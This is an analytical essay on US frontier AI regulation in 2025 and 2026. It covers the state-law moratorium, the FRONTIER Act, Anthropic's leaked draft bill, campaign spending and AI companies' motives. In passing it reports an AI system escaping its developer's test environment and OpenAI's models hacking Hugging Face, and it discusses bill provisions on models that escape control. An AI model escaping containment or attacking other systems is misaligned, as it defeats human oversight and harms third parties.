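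Amodei argued against it in a *New York Times* essay that June. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he said AI would advance too fast for a ten-year freeze, which could leave nobody actively overseeing it. He wanted a national standard requiring developers to disclose how they test their models and handle the risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published such policies, so the standard would have required little new work from them, but no federal law required them to continue.

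Two critics quoted by Reason thought Amodei underestimated the burden of state laws. Matthew Mittelsteadt, who favored a national transparency rule, said that fifty state rules could make models harder to understand. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said the leading state proposals also included audits, liability and even criminal penalties. Their arguments support replacing state laws with a federal standard, but the moratorium did not include one. The three frontier laws that states later passed were milder than Chilson feared and rely on fines rather than criminal penalties.

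On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Anthropic had opposed the moratorium, even though it would have spared the company and its competitors from state rules and probably saved the company money.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump tried to achieve part of the same result without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. The order also called for a bill to preempt state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

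A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the order's only leverage was the threat of lawsuits and lost funding. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act the same month, and Illinois adopted its stricter law the following July.

The administration's view of AI risk then began to change. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The White House responded with a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to evaluate such abilities before a model's release (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). On June 12 the government went much further and used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, points out that these controls were never designed for AI models and gave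 the company no due process.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to co-sponsor a preemption bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after the Mythos announcement. In early June 2026 they released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Unlike the moratorium, it included substantial federal rules.

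The draft's main duties would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. These developers would have to publish a safety framework and report on each new model before deploying it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that they would also have to hire "independent verification organizations", outside auditors licensed by a federal AI center in the Commerce Department. The auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough, whereas the Illinois audits mostly check whether a developer keeps its promises.

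Bullock thought this could work much better than the state laws. In Illinois the developer pays its auditor, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for audits, so auditors may compete to be the least troublesome. A federal agency could revoke an auditor's license for being too lenient. It could also set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. California has no realistic way to do this, and Bullock says that Musk's xAI complies with the state's law by publishing a framework with very little in it.

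In return, states would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. The draft defined development to include training a model, adjusting it and deciding whether it was safe enough to release. Bullock expected courts to look at what a state law did rather than how legislators had worded it. The Supreme Court had done this when it struck down a California ban on selling meat from mistreated pigs, because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let California do. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state law on chatbots for children if a developer could obey it only by retraining its model.

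The draft would also have blocked laws that states had not yet written. Bullock considered this its most serious fault, because AI risks were likely to grow between 2027 and 2029 and states had found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. He called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but thought it would do more harm than good unless the sponsors narrowed the preemption.

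Others objected for opposite reasons. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter". A group of House Democrats working on AI said the draft fell short of what was needed. A safety organization told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

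On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and two more members from each party introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. In the announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the Democrat Scott Peters credited researchers and advocacy groups with improving the earlier draft. The Republican Erin Houchin pointed out that an AI system had escaped from its developer's test environment that week.

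The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sorts their developers by size. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The strictest duties begin at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. At that size, a licensed auditor must also assess whether the developer's precautions are adequate.

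Precautions are adequate under the bill if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $50 billion in expected benefits and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $10 billion. A very useful model can therefore be quite dangerous and still meet the standard. The result also depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

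The licensing rules give auditors a reason to be strict. An auditor applying for a license must show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain how it will test for danger. It loses the license if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make.

The Commerce Secretary could also order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. Violators of such an order could face criminal charges and civil penalties of up to $10 million, according to PolicyRisk, another tracker. Bullock had complained that the June draft did not make clear what would happen to a developer whose precautions were inadequate, and the emergency power partly addresses that complaint.

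The sponsors also narrowed the preemption. The FRONTIER Act displaces state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but it leaves state consumer protection and child protection laws in place. This is close to what Bullock had called a very reasonable compromise, in which states give up only the kinds of rules that the federal government adopts itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, still called for further changes in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

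The bill lets officials raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models could fall outside the law until Congress amends it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in June

The two developers published federal plans within eight days of each other, around the time of the Obernolte-Trahan draft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan specified preemption in far more detail than the methods for measuring risk, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. An innocent explanation is that a preemption clause is easy to draft, while nobody yet has a settled way to measure how dangerous a model is. But if Congress enacted such a plan as written, state rules could disappear well before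 the federal ones worked.

In an essay released with Anthropic's plan, Amodei wrote that it was time to "go beyond transparency" to binding rules. He compared AI models to airplanes and proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists the risks he wanted the government to test for: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Amodei had taken a similar position in Senate testimony in 2023, but Anthropic then resisted fixed rules in California before he returned to it in the essay.

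### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic then turned its plan into legislative text and shared it privately with a few congressional offices. *Politico* published the draft on October 16, 2026. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished 37-page document, last edited on September 29, with an empty findings section and blanks for some of the penalties. The draft does not mention Anthropic, but Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, confirmed that it came from his team's work.

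The draft would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, but it uses a $500 million revenue test to identify the largest developers. They would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and have outside evaluators examine their models every 180 days.

The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license, and they could certify their own qualifications. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

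The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model.

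The draft would preempt state rules on safety disclosures, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States would keep their laws on children, privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the draft, unlike the FRONTIER Act, would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

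| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train a covered model | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Size of developer with the main duties | $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, with stricter duties at $5 billion and $10 billion | $500 million in revenue |
| Who may evaluate | For the largest developers, organizations that Commerce licenses | Organizations that register with Commerce and certify themselves |
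| How often | Annual audit, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers | Every 180 days |
| Harm that counts as catastrophic | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same figures |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| Federal power to tighten standards | Commerce writes minimum requirements and reviews them every year | None for evaluators or for what counts as safe |
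| State laws displaced | Transparency, auditing and incident reporting on catastrophic risk | Much the same, plus any state power to suspend a model over such risk |

The two bills do not differ on the 50 casualties and the $1 billion that news reports concentrated on. The FRONTIER Act covers more kinds of disaster, such as those involving chemical or nuclear weapons and serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight, but the greater difference is who decides whether to suspend a model. If an evaluator discovered that a model on public sale could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend the model that day and defend the decision afterward. Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would have three days to report the danger, and the model could remain on sale until Commerce had prepared its case and convinced a judge.

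The size tests would also cover different companies. A start-up that had spent $2 billion on AI over three years but taken in only $60 million would have to publish a framework under the FRONTIER Act, though its revenue would be well below the threshold in Anthropic's draft.

### The critics' case

Safety advocates who had often sided with Anthropic attacked the draft within days. Bullock, quoted by Hashim, predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". If one evaluator charges $5 million and occupies a developer's safety staff for three months, while another charges $1 million and finishes in a week, the developer has an obvious reason to choose the second. Under the FRONTIER Act, the second evaluator would at least risk losing its license.

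Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had praised OpenAI's support for the Illinois audits, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". It would require the court to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objected that it did not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. This omission may matter less than it seems, because Commerce would already have had to prove an imminent risk of mass harm. But the judge would also have to decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and in a close case this rule and the one on harm would both favor the developer.

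Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model, because states could no longer seek one. Hashim added that the draft would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so with state rules gone as well, only Congress could respond to new dangers. Hashim found this hard to reconcile with the view of Anthropic's own co-founder Jack Clark that AI might be fully able to improve itself within about a year.

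Hashim acknowledged that the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some places. It had good provisions on how AI companies should secure their systems, and it addressed models that escape containment and the risks of automating AI research. Its lower computing threshold would also cover models that the FRONTIER Act leaves out. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, another critic, still doubted that enacting the draft would be better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would displace.

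### Anthropic's defense

An Anthropic spokesperson first described the draft bill's contents as "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Cimino then gave a longer defense, which *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints with replies. Cimino said that congressional offices had asked what Anthropic's plan would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company wanted.

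Cimino largely conceded on preemption. He said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and then only narrowly. The company would rewrite the clause to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. But he said some members of Congress would not vote for any AI law that did not limit regulation somewhere.

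Cimino defended the courts' role more openly. He called the power to halt a model substantial and wanted to guard it against abuse, though he agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody could use the power. He compared the procedure to emergency court orders against dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz replied that a judge can issue such an order before hearing from the employer, and that an AI disaster might be irreversible. He wanted to let officials suspend a model first and let the developer challenge the decision quickly in court.

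Anthropic had recent experience of the abuse it feared. In June the government had forced it to withdraw Fable 5 under a law written for other purposes, and Hashim thought the draft was the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious administration. A statute with clear conditions and rapid review would address that fear without making Commerce go to court first. Amodei's comparison with aviation also suggests this approach, since the FAA can ground an airliner without a judge's permission, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order in 2019.

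Cimino said the casualty and damage figures came directly from California law and did not protect companies from liability, but he agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them.

Later in October Amodei replied to Calvin in public. He listed decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political favor, including its work on SB 53, and said the company had argued for a stronger version of that law than California passed. Mowshowitz (2026), who reprints the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reads Amodei as accepting that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better.

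Amodei gave a fuller account on December 7. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach, and his team had gone beyond its task by producing a complete document. He had not read it. He called its preemption language too broad but said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed, and he promised to join the company's state and federal lobbying personally.

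This account is believable on preemption, because Cimino had promised to rewrite the clause within days of the leak. It explains the court requirement less well, since Cimino had defended that as a deliberate choice. The draft is unusually good evidence because Anthropic wrote it for legislators and did not expect the public to see it. Outsiders could compare the company's private requests with Amodei's public ones from June, as researchers did with Philip Morris's files. Both versions included mandatory evaluations and a way to block models, but the private version made blocking much harder than the public comparison with aviation had suggested.

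### OpenAI's speed limits

OpenAI was meanwhile asking for stricter federal rules than it had in years. In September 2026 it called on Congress to pass mandatory national requirements before adjourning. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the requirements would depend on what a model can do and would include testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before deployment.

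On November 1, two days before the midterm elections, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that OpenAI would soon propose "speed limits", meaning new mandatory safeguards for the most powerful systems. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that "people should always remain in control of this technology". The company planned to press Congress harder, starting in the lame-duck session before new members arrived in January.

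The phrase "speed limits" suggests a rule that would slow AI development, but it could also describe one that only requires tests before release. Lehane did not name a threshold, a regulator or a penalty. Until OpenAI publishes a text, it has endorsed speed limits only in principle, and the September proposals are better evidence of what it would accept.

The announcement was also part of a publicity campaign. OpenAI planned to start calling data centers "AI compute campuses", offer new commitments to the towns that host them and influence the 2028 presidential candidates. Lehane attributed the urgency to the rapid progress of AI. VandeHei and Allen presented the plans as an attempt to adapt to a Congress that was about to become less friendly to the industry. Both explanations could be true, since the summer's incidents had made both legislators and developers more worried.

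### Campaign money

AI companies and their executives also spent heavily to influence who would write the rules. The largest group, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its main donors were Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. It wanted a single national framework instead of state laws, and its first declared target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

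Meta set up its own groups, which focused on state elections. By February 2026 it had committed $65 million to them, according to *The New York Times*, with $45 million going to the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million to a group in California.

Anthropic supported the other side. That month it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action. The group backs candidates from both parties who favor AI safeguards, and it opposes preempting state laws without a strong federal replacement.

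| Group | Main donors | Early funding | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | $125 million raised by the end of 2025 | A national framework in place of state laws |
| Meta's groups | Meta | $65 million committed by February 2026 | Electing state candidates friendly to the AI industry |
| Public First Action | Anthropic, among others | $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 | AI safeguards, and no preemption without a strong federal law |

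These sums cover only the early part of the election, when the industry's side had much more money. The Brockmans gave their own money, so Leading the Future does not represent OpenAI, but its aim conflicts with OpenAI's campaign for matching state laws, as Stan pointed out. Anthropic's gift also fits awkwardly with its draft bill, which would have preempted state laws in exchange for a federal standard that many safety advocates considered weak.

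### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and will take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the news site Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. But it did not think AI had decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the results are weak evidence that voters punished candidates for their views on AI.

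The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the new members take office on January 3, it lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A Democratic majority could then ask for stronger federal powers or leave the states more freedom, although President Trump could veto any resulting bill.

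The elections therefore changed what developers could expect if Congress passed no federal law that winter. In 2025 the likely alternative to a moratorium was a few state transparency laws, but by December 2026 it was stricter state laws, a less friendly Congress, or both. Like the carmakers of 1967, a developer that wanted a federal ceiling now had reason to make more concessions to get it. It also had reason to hurry, because Republicans controlled Congress only until January.

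## Which motives fit the AI developers' record

The hope of heading off stricter state rules explains much of what AI developers asked of Congress. It does not explain why Anthropic opposed a moratorium that would have freed it from those rules, or why OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill that would have limited its liability. The other motives may explain more, but the evidence for them varies widely by company.

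### Excluding competitors

The best-known accusation came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

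Jack Clark, whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei answered in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that California's SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

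The exemption is the stronger part of this reply. Most start-ups build products on other companies' models, but a few train their own and compete with Anthropic. A rule could exempt the start-ups that are customers and still hold back the ones that compete. Sacks's argument about the states was weak, though, because Scott Wiener introduced both California bills, Anthropic never fully endorsed the first one, and Clark criticized New York's original bill.

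The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left the White House. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favor smaller ones. Sacks replied that a "DMV for AI" (named after the state offices that license drivers) would make models wait in long queues for approval.

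Queues for approval are a serious concern because a start-up with one model earns nothing while it waits, while a large company can keep selling its older models. This concern applies to the licenses OpenAI proposed in 2023, and could apply to the aviation-style regulator Amodei proposed in 2026. It does not apply to the three state laws, which let developers release models without approval. Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, despite regulations that big chains probably find easier to meet. But opening a restaurant is cheap, and few companies can train frontier models, so keeping out even one of them would reduce competition more than keeping out one restaurant.

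The thresholds in the state laws make exclusion a less likely motive. The main duties in California, New York and Illinois apply only to developers that exceed a computing threshold and also have more than $500 million in revenue, which few start-ups have. A computing threshold alone could cover more start-ups. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs $14 million, while a run of 10²⁶ costs $140 million. Many well-funded start-ups could afford the smaller run, and some could afford the larger one.

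Compliance costs the largest developers little relative to their revenue. Microsoft had nearly 350 specialists in technology governance in 2023. If each cost $300,000 a year, the total would be about $105 million. That is 21 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, but 0.16 percent for Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was $65 billion in August 2026. The state laws probably require much less. Ten such specialists and a $2 million audit would cost $5 million, which is 1 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold and half a percent of the cost of a $1 billion training run.

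Most experts interviewed outside the companies feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews in January and February 2024 with 17 specialists in AI policy, none of them then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors. One of them said that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. Another thought developers were not yet seeking such barriers because they had not succeeded commercially. Anthropic's revenue shows that this second reason no longer holds.

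Thresholds can also come to cover smaller firms. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a threshold set at today's frontier will soon cover a far broader range of models. A revenue threshold slows this but does not stop it. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months of 2025. A start-up growing that fast would go from $100 million to $500 million in about seven months, though by then it could probably afford to comply.

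Exclusion is a more plausible motive among the large developers. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that big companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them. Anthropic first published a safety policy in 2023, so SB 53 required less new work from it than from a large rival without one. But the advantage was small if xAI could comply by publishing a nearly empty framework, as Bullock says it did.

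Open-weight developers, whose models anyone can download and modify, would find some rules harder to follow than others. They can publish a framework or hire an auditor as easily as other developers can. But, as Ball points out, they cannot guarantee that nobody will remove a model's safeguards, so a requirement for adequate precautions, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, could be much harder for them to meet. Amodei said in August that he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their risks, but he has not yet explained how.

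Anthropic's position on chips fits the exclusion motive better. Amodei objects to selling advanced American chips to China, and a ban would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors while costing Anthropic little. It might even leave more chips for Anthropic to buy. Amodei cites national security, as do senators such as Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley. Anthropic also refuses to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies, which Amodei says has cost it significant revenue.

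Several writers think AI rules are especially likely to protect incumbents. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists in Yandle's theory. *AI safety and regulatory capture* (Metcalf, 2025) argues that the field has enormous potential for capture and describes the injustices that captured rules could create. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) surveys reactions to new technologies since the printing press and concludes that laws written for one technology tend to entrench incumbents. Dickinson prefers general law, such as the right to sue for harm. These are good reasons to write AI rules carefully, but they do not show why a particular developer supported a particular bill.

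### Selling a replacement

DuPont could gain from limits on CFCs because its customers would not otherwise have switched to a more expensive substitute. AI developers do not need a law to sell their newest models, since customers switch when the new models work better.

Mandatory tests and audits will create new business, but mostly for companies other than the AI developers. The independent auditors that Illinois requires stand to benefit in much the same way as makers of catalytic converters did in the 1970s.

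A reputation for safety is the closest thing the developers have to DuPont's substitutes. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) cites documents in which the European Parliament's archive unit says that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models on written principles, ensures that a model follows rules. If regulation made customers care more about safety, a developer with such a reputation could win sales. Limits on open-weight models would also send some of their users to companies that sell access to closed models. Both gains are possible, but there is little sign that either led a developer to support a bill.

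### Limiting liability

This motive fits OpenAI's support for Illinois SB 3444, whose liability shield it later disavowed, and little else that the four companies have done.

Some people with no developer to protect have proposed a similar exchange. Ball would let developers volunteer for oversight by government-authorized private bodies, and developers that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse of their models. This would require more of developers than SB 3444, which would have shielded a developer that followed a protocol it had written itself. But Ball's proposal shows that someone can favor a liability shield without hoping to avoid paying for a disaster.

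The shield would not have helped with OpenAI's more immediate legal problems. Kahn notes that the company faces legal scrutiny over ChatGPT's interactions with young people, and such cases would fall far short of the bill's threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. OpenAI would have gained only if it thought a catastrophe was likely enough to be worth protecting against.

By 2026, Anthropic also had a great deal to lose in court, yet it opposed the bill, so the size of a company's potential losses cannot explain the disagreement.

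### Heading off stricter rules

The desire to avoid differing state laws is the best-supported motive, and it applies to companies that opposed regulation as well as those that backed it. Google and Meta lobbied for a moratorium on state laws. OpenAI asked for relief from state rules in 2025, then promoted matching state laws when Congress failed to act.

A company can also try to prevent a law by regulating itself. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land ahead of a wildfire to deprive it of fuel. They examined how companies present several technologies and how each could affect regulation. In their account, developers describe safety tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments but too immature to support a law. In 2023 OpenAI called the evaluation of AI risks "nascent" and urged the government to help improve it. In 2024 Amodei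 cited the same immaturity as "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

The two claims are compatible, because a company may reasonably use an imperfect test for its own decisions without wanting a legislature to write it into law. Yew and Judge do not argue that the safety techniques are ineffective, and they explain how an argument can delay regulation, not why a company made it. If the argument was sincere, companies should drop it as testing improves. Amodei partly did so in June 2026, when he called for binding tests. But Anthropic's draft bill still gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for testers.

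AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* similarly charges that industry expertise led the federal government's voluntary testing agreements, and that large parts of the industry then fought SB 1047 even though it covered only a very narrow class of models.

Wei and colleagues asked 17 experts how companies influence policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or steering officials toward some problems and solutions and away from others. Thirteen named direct advocacy, ten named influence over academic research, and nine named control over the information officials receive. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The interviews reflect what a small group of informed people believed in early 2024, before most of the fights over specific bills.

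*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a paper from the AI Accountability Lab, lists 27 patterns of corporate capture and identifies 249 cases of them in 100 articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. The count shows that these tactics appear often in press coverage, but it doesn't measure how often they changed a rule.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examined one formal channel, using 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal requests and proposals about AI. The researchers used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked the results against comments they had labeled by hand. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if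 businesses were overwhelming regulators with technical material. Businesses also cited websites far more often than research.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. But their business category includes many companies besides frontier developers, and a comment can be influential without citing anything. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, which leave no such record. The study therefore weakens one account of how companies might head off strict rules, but it provides little evidence about whether they do.

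### Concern about harm

Some people at these companies asked for regulation before the companies had much of a market to protect. In January 2020 Clark, then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield published *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. They objected that AI safety depended largely on companies' voluntary efforts and proposed a new system of regulation. OpenAI released ChatGPT almost three years later, so Clark cannot have invented this concern to protect the company's sales. But the paper is evidence only about Clark, not about what OpenAI or Anthropic wants now that each has a large business to defend.

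Warnings can also be bad for business. The investor Gavin Baker complained in August 2026 that Amodei had made the public more hostile to AI while communities were opposing new data centers. Philip Morris supported regulation to improve its image, whereas Baker thought Amodei's warnings were damaging the image of the whole AI industry. However, a developer that warns that its model is dangerously capable also publicizes the model's capability.

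A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives. The Department of Defense gave Anthropic a $200 million agreement in July 2025, so the company had valuable business to lose when it refused to give way in a dispute over military use of AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* lists autonomous weapons among the questions at issue. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk during the dispute in 2026, and a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction on March 26.

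On November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). Smaller-scale research continued.

The delay may have done very little to reduce the danger. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group itself wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

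That estimate measures the delay's benefit to the public, not its cost to Anthropic. Suppose the new model would add 10 percent to revenue of $65 billion a year. Six weeks without it would cost about $750 million in sales. Anthropic could recover part of this by using its chips for other work, and its reputation may have improved. The delay could still have been expensive for the company while doing little for anyone else. If so, it would be fairly good evidence of concern, but we still would not know whether Anthropic would accept a law that let officials order such a delay.

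OpenAI also slowed down after its models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It paused parts of its training for two weeks, and in August it was still holding back some of its largest runs. This is weaker evidence of concern for the public, because a company whose models have just attacked another business has its own reasons to stop and fix the problem.

Employees of frontier developers signed an open letter that year asking for the ability to pace AI development. OpenAI replied that the world might need to do this "at some point in the future", according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The reply gave no date or trigger, so it did not commit the company to any action.

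### Innocent reasons for changing position

A company may oppose one bill and support a later one because the bills differ. Amodei told KQED, in *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, that the precise tests in SB 1047 would have been too rigid and soon out of date, and that SB 53 struck a better balance. This is believable because Anthropic had named the provisions it disliked more than a year before it endorsed SB 53, and an explanation first given after the change in position would deserve less trust.

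A change in Congress can have the same effect. A company that has always wanted a federal law may turn to the states when Congress fails to act, as OpenAI did in 2026. A preference for federal law does not explain OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, since the federal bills it preferred required no testing.

OpenAI asked for licenses in 2023, for rules that would not slow it down in 2025, and for mandatory testing in 2026. Anthropic asked for mandatory tests in 2023, for safety plans that companies would write themselves in 2024, and for mandatory tests again in 2026. New evidence can also change an honest person's mind, and plenty emerged in the summer of 2026. But models grew more capable throughout this period, so concern about their dangers should have moved both companies steadily toward stricter rules.

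Something besides evidence of danger must explain the middle step in each case. OpenAI could say that stronger Chinese competition had made slow rules a greater disadvantage. Anthropic could say that it objected to a new state agency setting fixed rules, not to testing. Both explanations are reasonable, but so is the strategic one, that the threat of strict federal rules had receded by 2025.

### The four companies compared

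The tests from the Philip Morris case give different results for each company.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backed a specific text that would bind it | Yes, including Illinois SB 315 | Yes, including SB 53 before it passed | Signed the EU code of practice | Refused to sign the EU code |
| Accepted enforcement and later tightening | Accepted state enforcement in 2026 after opposing it in 2024 | Accepted fines, but its draft bill gave Commerce no power to raise standards | Lobbied for the 2025 moratorium | Lobbied for the 2025 moratorium |
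| Took the same position everywhere | No | Mostly, but its private draft was weaker than its public proposal | Mostly | Yes |
| Took a position likely to cost it money | Supported audits, at modest cost | Opposed the moratorium | Little sign of it | No |

OpenAI's record looks most like strategic support. It asked for milder rules when strict regulation seemed unlikely and tougher ones when the threat returned. The Decoder also mentions reports that it used legal threats to pressure supporters of SB 53, a law it later endorsed. The best evidence against this reading is its support for annual audits in Illinois. If OpenAI still defends those audits when nobody is threatening anything stricter, its support will look more sincere.

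The evidence for concern about harm as a motive is strongest for Anthropic. It was the only major AI company to back SB 53 openly while the bill was pending, and it opposed a moratorium that would probably have saved it money. The main evidence against this motive is Anthropic's private draft bill. But after the forced withdrawal of Fable 5, the company could be acting from both concern about harm and a wish to limit the government's power over its products.

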